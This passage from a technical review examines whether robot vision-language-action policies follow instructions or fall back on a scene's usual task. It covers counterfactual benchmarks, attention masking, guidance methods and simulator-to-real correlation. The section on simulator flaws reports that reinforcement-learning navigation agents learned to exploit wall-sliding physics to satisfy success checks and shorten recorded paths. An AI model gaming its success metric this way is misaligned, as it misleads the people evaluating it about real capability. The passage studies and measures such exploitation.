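| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT behaves almost exactly like the policy that always delivers the soup. π0 completes the original task in 45.0% of episodes when the instruction specifies a different one, but it completed only 18.5% of ordinary LIBERO episodes without an instruction. The two rates come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, π0 seems to need some instruction to act well, and then often does the scene's usual task anyway. A test that only removed the instruction would have greatly overstated how well π0 follows instructions.

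The averages also hide large differences between suites. X-VLA completes 47.6% of CF-Long episodes but no more than 4.4% in any other suite. π0.5's completion rate ranges from 5.8% on CF-Object to 24.4% on CF-Spatial.

Hou and Zhao (2026) found a similar result with a second benchmark, *LangGap*. They wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was feasible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Of the new tasks, it did best on those that named a different action on a drawer (31.7%) or a different object (29.3%). When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 episodes.

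However, π0.5 doesn't always fall back on the scene's usual task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction or the scene and labelled what π0.5 did in 381 episodes. It repeated the original task in 52% of them and did some other task from its training in 15%. Only 4% showed no coherent movement. The switches to other tasks were common on Goal, where ten instructions share one scene. In those cases the instruction affected the robot's behaviour, but it triggered a movement from training that wasn't the one requested. This fits Xie and Alanwar's cue-conflict experiment, in which π0.5 neither reliably obeyed the instruction nor reliably ignored it.

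### Removing the usual target

If the usual target draws the arm away from the requested object, removing that target from the table should help the arm reach the requested one. Fang and colleagues first mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials of CF-Spatial tasks. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual target. With a counterfactual instruction, they were spread between the usual target and the requested object. With no instruction, most were at the usual target.

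They then removed the usual target from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same counterfactual instructions.

| Policy | Touches the named object, before and after | Completes the new task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled when the competing object was removed, although the scene then looked less like the training data. Some of the gain may come from having one object fewer to bump into or pick up by mistake. But π0.5 evidently can do many of these tasks, since it completed more than half of them without the competing object. That object doesn't explain all the failures, because OpenVLA-OFT still missed the named object about two times in three when its usual target was absent.

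### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues also propose a way to give the instruction more weight without retraining the policy. At each step, Counterfactual Action Guidance computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one from vision alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference is an estimate of what the instruction contributes, and the method multiplies it by a factor $\omega$:

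$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose a policy would move the gripper 2 cm to the right based on vision alone, but only 1 cm to the right when also given the instruction. With $\omega = 3$, the gripper moves $2 + 3(1-2) = -1$, or 1 cm to the left. With $\omega = 1$, the policy is unchanged. Larger values reduce the scene's influence but eventually make the arm clumsy, so Fang and colleagues use 1.5 for most policies and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

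The training-free version gets the vision-only action by running the same policy without an instruction. The other version trains a separate model that never receives language. The table gives results for both versions on LIBERO-CF with π0.5.

| Version of π0.5 | Touches the named object | Completes the new task | Completes the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
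| Training-free guidance | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance with a separate vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance is better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With the separate model, completions of the original task fall by 24.7 percentage points but completions of the new task rise by only 8.5, so the remaining episodes must end with neither done. Guidance also has little effect when a policy ignores its instruction, because the two actions are then nearly the same and multiplying their difference barely changes the result. This may be why training-free guidance raises OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

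*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports an independent test of the training-free version on three of the four suites. π0.5's success rate rose from 12.3% to 17.9%, a slightly larger gain than Fang and colleagues found on those suites. But its success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell substantially, from 96.7% to 87.7%, even though the method is supposed to preserve performance on familiar tasks.

Fang and colleagues also tested guidance on a real arm, using the separate vision-only model. Each scene had one main task with 20 demonstrations and two other tasks with one demonstration each, or none if the object was meant to be new. On average, guidance raised contact with the right object by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2. The gains were uneven. In one scene with three identical cups, most of the training data showed the arm picking up the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup,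 π0.5 reached for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and in 12 with it.

Guidance can't supply a skill that the policy lacks, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar tasks and ran ten trials of each:

| Task | No demonstrations, without and with guidance | Two demonstrations, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
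| Put the cup on the plate | 3 → 8 | 8 → 9 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 → 0 | 8 → 8 |
| Pick up the left cup | 0 → 0 | 4 → 8 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 → 0 | 2 → 5 |

Without demonstrations, guidance helped only on the task that π0.5 could already sometimes do. Picking up the left cup takes much the same movement as picking up the middle one, so the policy may have failed to connect the word "left" with a place on the table rather than lacked the necessary movement.

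### Scenes where only the instruction identifies the task

LIBERO-CF tests policies whose training data let them ignore the instruction. Two newer benchmarks change the training data too.

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires every scene to offer at least two actions the robot could physically carry out, only one of which matches the instruction. The robot must pick one of six different kinds of object in the category tasks, one of three objects of the same kind in the attribute tasks (such as the red one), and one of two objects of the same kind in the spatial tasks, based on its position relative to a third object. In the last type of task, the instruction also specifies a destination.

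They score each stage separately. Reach means the gripper came close to the correct object, and Lift means it picked the object up. They fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on 100 new episodes of each task.

| Policy | Category, reach / lift | Attribute, reach / lift | Spatial, reach / lift | Pick and place, reach object / complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82% / 57% | 81% / 62% | 46% / 15% | 88% / 36% |
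| GR00T N1.7 | 76% / 17% | 76% / 7% | 50% / 1% | 60% / 5% |
| Motus | 41% / 10% | 69% / 17% | 51% / 2% | 57% / 1% |
| π0 | 34% / 4% | 44% / 5% | 36% / 2% | 64% / 3% |

On tasks with instructions about attributes, GR00T N1.7 reaches the right object in 76% of episodes but then fails to lift it, so its success rate understates how well it follows those instructions. On the spatial tasks, none of the four policies does noticeably better than reaching the right object about half the time, which is what a policy would achieve if it recognised the kind of object but ignored words such as "left of".

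Zhao and colleagues also kept 100 category scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. π0.5 reached the requested object in 74% of scenes with the original instruction and in 72% when they asked for another visible object. This looks far better than its result on LIBERO-CF, but the test is easier because the scenes were new to π0.5, so it had no usual task in them that could compete with the instruction. The result shows that π0.5 can use an object's name to choose a target, but it doesn't show whether π0.5 would do so in a scene it strongly associates with another task.

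The policy also reached for something in 99% to 100% of scenes, and lifted something in about two-thirds, when the instruction was empty, contained only the word "object" or named an object that wasn't there. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of a visual shortcut. But every demonstration includes a grasp, so the policy had no chance to learn that it should sometimes keep still.

Wilcox and colleagues follow a similar principle in MESA. Each demonstration and test episode has its own scene with its own set of extra objects, and every scene allows several combinations of object and destination. The best of seven trained policies, π0.5, averages 52.0% with one arm and 48.7% with two.

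Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the tasks require language by giving π0.5 instructions drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Its success with one arm dropped sharply, and it succeeded only when it happened to guess the intended task. This confirms that π0.5 depends on the instruction in MESA, but a policy trained without language might still find a visual cue to the task. Testing that would take a separate experiment.

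MESA also counts how often a policy completes one of the other feasible tasks in the scene. If $S$ is the success rate and $D$ the rate of completing a wrong task, the language following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

On familiar one-arm tasks, π0.5 has $S = 62.8\%$ and $L = 87.6\%$, so $D$ is about 9%. In most of its failures there, it completes no task at all. With unfamiliar kinds of object, $S$ is 26.4% and $L$ is 44.1%, so $D$ is about 33%, and it completes a wrong task more often than the right one. Its mistakes are often understandable, such as picking up an apple instead of a peach or a tomato.

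GPT-6.1-Sol, a general AI model, controlled the two-arm robot without any training on MESA. It did worse than the trained policy, π0.5, on familiar tasks (41.2% compared with 68.7%) but much better with unfamiliar kinds of object (52.4% compared with 18.6%). With those objects, its language following rate was 79.5%, compared with 28.7% for π0.5. The trained policy is more skilful, but it often fails to match an unfamiliar name to the right object.

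### Ignored instructions and missing skills

Some counterfactual instructions require movements that nobody demonstrated in the scene. A policy trained there to pick up a box may not have learned to grip a bottle, and would then fail even if it identified the bottle correctly. A low success rate on new instructions can therefore come from poor use of language, missing motor skills, or both.

Measuring contact separately from success partly answers this objection, because touching an object takes less skill than grasping it and putting it somewhere. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touches the named object in 30.8% of episodes and completes the task in 13.2%. In the 17.6% where it touches the right object but fails the task, the cause may well be a lack of skill. But it never touches the object in the other 69.2%, and a weak grip can't explain that. OpenVLA-OFT never touches the object in 95.3% of episodes.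 *APT* (2026) also reports instruction following separately from physical success. In the suite where its policy differed most from π0.5, the policy followed the instruction in 82% of episodes, compared with 62% for π0.5.

Contact is an imperfect measure, though, because an arm can brush against the right object on its way to the wrong one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* counts only the object on which the gripper first closes. On three LIBERO-CF suites, π0.5 closed first on the right object in 17.7% of episodes, compared with 23.8% by contact in Fang and colleagues' results. Success rates in the two studies differ by less than half a percentage point on each suite, so the change of measure probably explains most of the gap. Both measures also depend on the policy's skill at reaching, and the tests with moved objects showed that policies often lack this skill outside the area covered by their demonstrations.

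When only the destination changes, the object a robot touches doesn't show whether it followed the instruction, because it has to pick up the same object either way. π0.5 failed completely on Hou and Zhao's new destinations, but it could have ignored the last words of the instruction or been unable to do the new placement. After they fine-tuned it on 56 demonstrations of a single new task, its success rate rose from 3.75% to 90%. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because demonstrations supply both the movement and the wording.

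Tests that keep the required skill constant are more informative. In one of Fang and colleagues' real scenes, the robot had to pick up a can of Coke, Sprite or Fanta, all the same shape. With the two less familiar drinks, π0.5 reached for the right can in 19 of 20 trials but picked it up in only 12, so most of the failures were in grasping. With the identical cups, it usually reached for the wrong one and picked it up without trouble.

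Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow to address this objection. Its new instructions call only for actions that appear in the training data, and it scores the choice of target (intent) separately from the physical result (execution). When familiar words were combined into new instructions, π0.5's intent score fell from 84–100% to 30–58%, depending on the type of scene, and its completion rate fell too. The execution score stayed within eight points of the intent score in every type of scene, so π0.5 can usually carry out the action when it chooses correctly, and missing motor skill explains little of the fall. Neither a stronger vision-language model nor classifier-free guidance, the technique from image generation that Fang and colleagues adapted, closed the gap.

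Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, kept the instruction the same and changed the image instead. They trained a small VLA on simple movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object, and included the opposite of each movement. With the matching image, 98% of its predicted movements were broadly in the instructed direction. With an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement, only 35% were, which is worse than choosing a direction at random. In this test the image contradicted the arm's recorded position, which would never happen on a working robot. But the policy could make both movements, so a missing skill can't explain why it so often made the wrong one.

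## Blocking pathways inside a policy to see what drives the arm

When an arm returns to the place where an object used to stand, the policy may have failed to locate the object in the image, or it may have located the object and sent the arm to the old place anyway. In the first case, the policy needs better vision or more varied training data. In the second, it may only need to make better use of what it already computes. Because the arm behaves the same way in both cases, researchers have to examine the policy's internal computations to tell them apart.

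### Attention, masking and linear probes

Most VLAs are transformers, which split their input into tokens. Here, these are small patches of the camera images and pieces of words. The model also has action tokens, from which it computes the arm's movement. In each layer, tokens collect information from one another, and attention is the weight one token gives to another. If the word "butter" gives high attention to the patches that show the butter, the policy has probably linked the name to the right place, but this doesn't show that the link affects the movement.

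Researchers use masking to test whether a connection between two groups of tokens matters to the policy. They set the attention between the groups to zero, so that no information passes directly between them, and run the policy again.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a policy's internal state to predict something, such as which object the instruction names. If the probe predicts well, the information is decodable, meaning the internal state contains it in an accessible form. The policy may still not use that information.

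### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, posted in November 2026, compares six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a reach if it closed on the requested object. In LIBERO-PRO's test with moved objects, the target swaps places with another object. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the target. π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 episodes and closed the gripper at the old position in 121.

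The old place is where the arm always goes in that scene, and also where it always goes for that instruction. To find out which of the two matters, the researchers kept the scene as it was in training and asked for a different object. Suppose the usual target is the soup, on the left. Someone asks for the butter, which stands at the back of this scene but stood on the right in all the demonstrations of picking it up. The arm could go to three places:

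- To the soup on the left. This is the scene shortcut, in which the policy does the scene's usual task despite the new instruction.
- To the right, where there is no butter. This is the instruction shortcut, in which the instruction retrieves the position that the named object had in training.
- To the butter at the back, as requested.

The table shows where the gripper first closed.

| Policy | Scene's usual target | Named object's training position | Named object |
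|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 79% | 1% |

The three π policies respond to the instruction, but they almost never go to the object it names. A test that recorded only whether the arm did the old task or the new one would not show this.

In nine trials, Chen and colleagues put another object in the target's old place and then shifted it slightly. π0.5 followed the shifted object each time, although it was the wrong one, so the arm doesn't just replay a fixed movement. Vision seems to guide the details of the movement after the policy has selected the wrong target.

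### Whether the policies locate the moved object

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* then measured attention from an object's name to the image. Moving a wine bottle raised the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the object's patches received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch when the instruction named the object, and 1.3 times as much when it named something else. For π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, the figure with the correct name was 0.8 to 1.5 times.

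All three π policies build on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which name attention follows a moved object. The π0.5 base model kept this ability through its pretraining on robot data, while the π0 and π0-FAST base models had lost it before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO. So π0 and π0.5 usually make the same mistake, but apparently for different reasons.

### Blocking the two routes in π0.5

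An instruction can affect π0.5's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the action tokens. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to the action tokens. The researchers masked each pathway in the tasks with moved targets.

They counted reaches more strictly here, leaving out those in two of the five tasks. In those two, the swap puts the target where other tasks' targets stood in training, so the arm might go there without having located it. By this count, the unmasked policy made 29 reaches in 200 episodes.

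| Blocked pathway | Reaches the moved object | Closes at its old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because they include all five tasks.)

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 of π0.5's reaches, so π0.5 was using information from that pathway to locate the object. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the old place. π0.5 therefore uses the object's current position, but information from the direct pathway often outweighs it. π0 made no reaches when either pathway was blocked, which fits its weak name attention.

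With both pathways blocked, the action tokens got no information about the instruction, but the arm still closed at the old place in 86 episodes. The scene alone must have caused this, so π0.5 also relies partly on the scene shortcut.

Masking could change behaviour just by disrupting the policy, so the researchers also kept the direct pathway open but sent a different instruction through it, while the image tokens still received the original one. In the orange juice task, this sent the gripper to the second object's training position in 16 of 50 episodes. The gripper never closed there when the direct pathway carried the original instruction or nothing. This is stronger evidence than the masking results, because general disruption wouldn't send the arm to the place associated with the substituted instruction.

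### Why ordinary LIBERO hides the conflict

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. In a larger repeat, it did so in 249 of 250 episodes with that pathway blocked and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway blocked. The object is exactly where it was in the demonstrations, so both pathways guide the arm to the same place, and training on these scenes does little to favor one over the other.

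Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, had already blocked the direct pathway on ordinary LIBERO. π0.5 still succeeded in 96.5% to 99.0% of episodes on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, though its success on Long fell from 93.5% to 39.0%. The pathway's harmful effect appears only when the object is moved from its usual position, so the first three suites alone would make the pathway seem unimportant.

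### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Since the two pathways pull the arm in different directions, the researchers behind *Seeing Is Not Reaching* strengthen one and weaken the other while the policy runs. π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into a short series of actions in ten small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity $v$, which specifies how to change the numbers. Pathway-Separated Guidance computes this velocity three times: normally, with the grounding pathway blocked ($v_{\text{no ground}}$) and with the direct pathway blocked ($v_{\text{no direct}}$). The differences estimate what each pathway contributes:

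$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no ground}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct}}$$

The method then uses a corrected velocity:

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d, \qquad a=5,\; b=1$$

In an invented one-dimensional example, positive numbers point toward the old place and negative numbers toward the moved object. Suppose $v = 2$, but blocking the grounding pathway would make it 3 and blocking the direct pathway would make it 1. Then $v_g = -1$ and $v_d = 1$, so $\tilde v = 2 - 5 - 1 = -4$, and the arm moves toward the object.

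Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, can't make this correction. If the two contributions simply add up, they cancel in this example, leaving nothing to amplify. In the test with moved objects, the guidance reduced π0.5's reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

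On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with moved targets, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers chose the weights $a$ and $b$ partly using episodes from this test. On the 280 episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the ones used to choose the weights, the gain was smaller, but success still doubled, from 13.9% to 28.2%. Success on ordinary LIBERO fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

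A policy that fails with a moved object may still have the skill to reach it. π0.5 never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, but reached it in 46 with guidance. Guidance doesn't change the policy's parameters or tell it where the milk is, so π0.5 must already have been able to find and reach it.

Guidance added no reaches for the BBQ sauce, whose name doesn't draw π0.5's attention to the right bottle. It also barely helped π0, which reached the target in 6 of 500 episodes with guidance and in none without it.

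Distance is another problem. For Goal targets moved more than 30 centimetres, guidance raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing the grounding contribution with a push toward the object's true position raised it to 81%, but task success was still only 18%, so getting to the object is only part of the difficulty at that distance.

### Decoding the instructed target

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies that go to the wrong object still contain information about the right one. It covers two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. When the instruction named another visible object in an Object scene, the four policies went to the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and to the named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 went to the original target in 80.8%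 of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

They then looked for effects of the instruction at three levels:

1. Task success. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% on Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal.
2. Intermediate actions. They applied each policy's own output layer to its earlier layers, to see what action the policy would produce at that point. Random sentences generally changed these actions most, followed by the name of another visible object and then the name of an absent one. This comparison used one successful episode per policy.
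3. Internal state. Linear probes identified the named object almost perfectly in both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning.

The instruction therefore affects the internal state of these policies even when the arm goes to the wrong object, which agrees with the masking results for π0.5. But the probes can't show that a policy has located the object. They use the internal state of the instruction tokens, and the instructions differ only in the object's name, so a probe could succeed by recognising a word. Jiang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy doesn't show that the policy uses the information or has linked it to the right object in the image.

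They also give an example in which π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce when the instruction asks for the BBQ sauce. This example may be unrepresentative, since BBQ sauce is the object for which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also found no useful name attention.

The two studies got different results on which shortcut π0.5 takes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that it went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that it did so in only 18% and usually went to the named object's training position. The choice of objects explains part of the difference. The Object suite has only two training positions, so the two shortcuts often lead to the same place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used five pairs of objects for which the shortcuts lead to different places. Jiang, Cao and colleagues used five replacement objects per scene, two of which share a training position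 with the original target, but that overlap would account for only about 40% of trials. In Xie and Alanwar's cue-conflict experiment, π0.5 completed the original task in 30% of episodes. The balance between the shortcuts seems to depend on details of the test that nobody has yet isolated.

### How cleanly the masks separate the routes

In π0.5, the instruction tokens collect information from the image before the action tokens use them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) shows this by copying parts of a policy's internal state from one run to another with the same instruction but with two objects in swapped positions. Copying only the text tokens from the later layers redirected the arm, so those tokens must have contained the target's location. Blocking the direct pathway therefore removes some information about the current scene as well as the instruction.

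Some of Shi, Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the masks work roughly as intended. When they blocked both the exchange between image and instruction tokens and the direct pathway, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of Spatial episodes, 46.0% of Object, 10.5% of Goal and 71.5% of Long. These rates are close to what Fang and colleagues found when they gave π0.5 no instruction, except on Object, where their rate was about 11 points higher.

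But when Shi, Ren and colleagues blocked only the exchange and left the direct pathway open, success on Long was 0%. Blocking the direct pathway as well raised it to 71.5%. Missing information can't explain that increase, so a mask can also put a policy into a state that it handles badly. The same may have happened to OpenVLA, which failed in every episode on all four suites when its action tokens could not use the prompt. A policy that only lacked the instruction should still be able to complete many of the Object tasks.

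The masking results with moved objects come from π0 and π0.5 on five simulated tasks, and such experiments require access to a model's internals. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that a policy uses to compute actions with the state from a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes with π0.5 and in 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7, compared with none when they left the state alone. The replaced state also contained the other task's image, though, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scene.

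## Simulator flaws and comparison with real robots

Researchers tested most of the policies described so far in simulators, whose physics is only approximate. An agent may learn to exploit errors in the physics. It can then use its camera, follow its instruction and satisfy the success check, yet move in a way that no real robot could. Researchers can detect this by running the same policies on a real robot and comparing the scores with those from the simulator.

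### Sliding along walls

Habitat, a simulator for navigation in scanned buildings, lets agents slide along walls by default, which real robots don't do. Many simulators and video games allow sliding because it makes steering smoother for people.

Sliding also distorted success weighted by path length (SPL), a metric that rewards short paths. For each successful episode, SPL compares the shortest possible path with the agent's path. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between the agent's positions before and after it. When an agent slid around an obstacle, that line could cut through the obstacle, making the recorded path shorter than any a robot could drive.

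Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to exploit this. They wanted to know whether results under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a PointNav competition held entirely in simulation, would carry over to a robot.

### Nine models in a real room and its copy

Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts, and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. They trained nine navigation models in other buildings, varying the sensors and whether training included sliding and random errors in movement. Each model attempted five routes per layout, three times on a small wheeled robot and three times in the simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 robot runs took 40.5 hours.

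They then computed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, the Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. A value near 1 means that models that score higher in simulation also score higher on the robot. Under the challenge settings, adapted to the robot's size, camera and turning angle, the coefficient for success was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. For SPL the coefficient was 0.60, and the simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

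They then tested the same trained models with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of movement noise. The best match came with sliding off and no noise. The coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five.

Kadian and colleagues chose these settings using the same nine models and robot runs, so 0.844 is probably higher than it would be for new models. Turning sliding off has a physical justification, but turning noise off does not, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. They suspect that their noise model was unrealistic.

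They also write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on real robots, but their results only partly support this. The three models trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 on the robot, slightly better than the 0.55 of the six trained without it. The room may have been too simple for the reliance on sliding to matter. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off at test time reduced the average SPL of those three from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46.

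### A default setting that stayed on

Most researchers now turn sliding off, but it remains on by default in Habitat. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) found that FGPrompt, a well-known project, still used it. FGPrompt is a small network trained only by reinforcement learning for image-goal navigation, in which an agent has to find the place where a given photograph was taken. Its published success rate of 92% was close to the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger network pretrained to compare pairs of images, so the pretraining seemed unnecessary.

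Monaci and colleagues checked the code of six projects, and all but FGPrompt's turned sliding off. They then trained both designs under identical conditions.

| Training | Test | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then more training without it | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

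Without sliding, the small network falls far behind DEBiT, so its apparent success without pretraining depended mostly on this simulator setting. In the third row, a trained agent with FGPrompt's design lost 29 percentage points when it could no longer slide, and it often got stuck against an obstacle until it ran out of steps.

This agent still did better than the one trained without sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't slide gets stuck so often in training that it rarely sees the goal, and so gets little practice comparing its view with the photograph. To check, they froze the image-processing part of each agent and trained a small network on its output to estimate where the photograph was taken. The estimate was within one metre and ten degrees in 18.4% of cases for the agent trained with sliding, and in 12.5% for the other. Unrealistic physics can therefore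 be useful in training, as long as the test leaves it out. Monaci and colleagues didn't use real robots, so their results don't show how well these agents would drive in an actual building.

### Pearson correlation and Mean Maximum Rank Violation

Studies of robot arms now usually report two measures of how well simulated scores match real ones. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

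$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The second measure, Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), depends on how bad the ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

MMRV is based on pairs of policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order. Each policy is assigned the largest gap in real success among the misranked pairs that include it, and MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies. A value of 0 is ideal, and confusing two nearly equal policies raises MMRV only slightly.

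Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a wrongly ordered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points (to C) |
| B | 70% | 70% | 10 points (to A or C) |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 points (to A) |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Both averages are 55%. The numerator is $25\cdot5 + 15\cdot15 + 5\cdot25 + 45\cdot45 = 2{,}500$ and the denominator is 2,900, so $r \approx 0.86$. The MMRV is $(20+10+20+0)/4 = 12.5$ percentage points, or 0.125.

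The simulation ranks the three useful policies in reverse order, so a developer who trusted it would choose C, the worst of the three. The correlation is 0.86 only because D fails everywhere, and without D it would be −1.

Neither $r$ nor MMRV measures how close the simulated success rates are to the real ones. If every simulated rate were exactly half the real one, $r$ would be 1 and MMRV would be 0.

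### Simulated copies of real scenes

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a short video of a real scene into a simulated scene, usually in less than an hour. They tested four VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one.

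They also fine-tuned these policies on LIBERO data and ran them on 90 LIBERO tasks. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real arm ranged from weak to strong. This is direct evidence that LIBERO scores are a poor predictor of which policy will work better on a robot.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also builds scenes from video. It compares five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones. The mean correlation between simulated and real results is 0.911, and the MMRV is 0.018.

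The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot company X Square Robot, gives a correlation of 0.84 between results in its simulator and results on the real robot. This was measured with a single policy on eight tasks, so it shows that the tasks that were harder for this policy on the robot also tended to be harder in simulation. It doesn't show that the simulator can be used to tell a better policy from a worse one. The 0.84 is also for a score that gives credit for partial progress, and the correlation for success is 0.74.

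The policy sometimes scored similarly on the real robot and in simulation but behaved differently. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but it picked up the spoon on the first try on the robot and typically needed about ten tries in simulation. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake changes the scene for the worse. In a task with a pair of glasses, a failed placement could fold the legs, and the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. X Square Robot found a correlation of 0.96 between real and simulated success on the five tasks that require less precision, so most of the mismatch comes from the other three.

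### A generated video in place of a physics engine

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned simulator. A video model trained on real-robot recordings generates what the cameras would show after each action, and the policy chooses its next action based on the generated images. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, then scores the video from 0 to 5.

Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies this way, starting from images recorded for RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot tests. Over 4,186 generated episodes, the policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The correlation dropped to 0.901 with a plain success rate instead of the six-level score, and to 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The six-level score gives a policy partial credit when the video model makes a mistake, for example when an object vanishes as the gripper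 touches it.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft cabin and an underwater station. Scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could help where real tests are impractical. However, nobody ran the robots in those places, so the comparison is with real scores from ordinary rooms. If the same policies tend to be best everywhere, almost any reasonable test will agree with the leaderboard. Such agreement can't show that a generated scene predicts what would happen in the real place.

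### Three simulators against one robot

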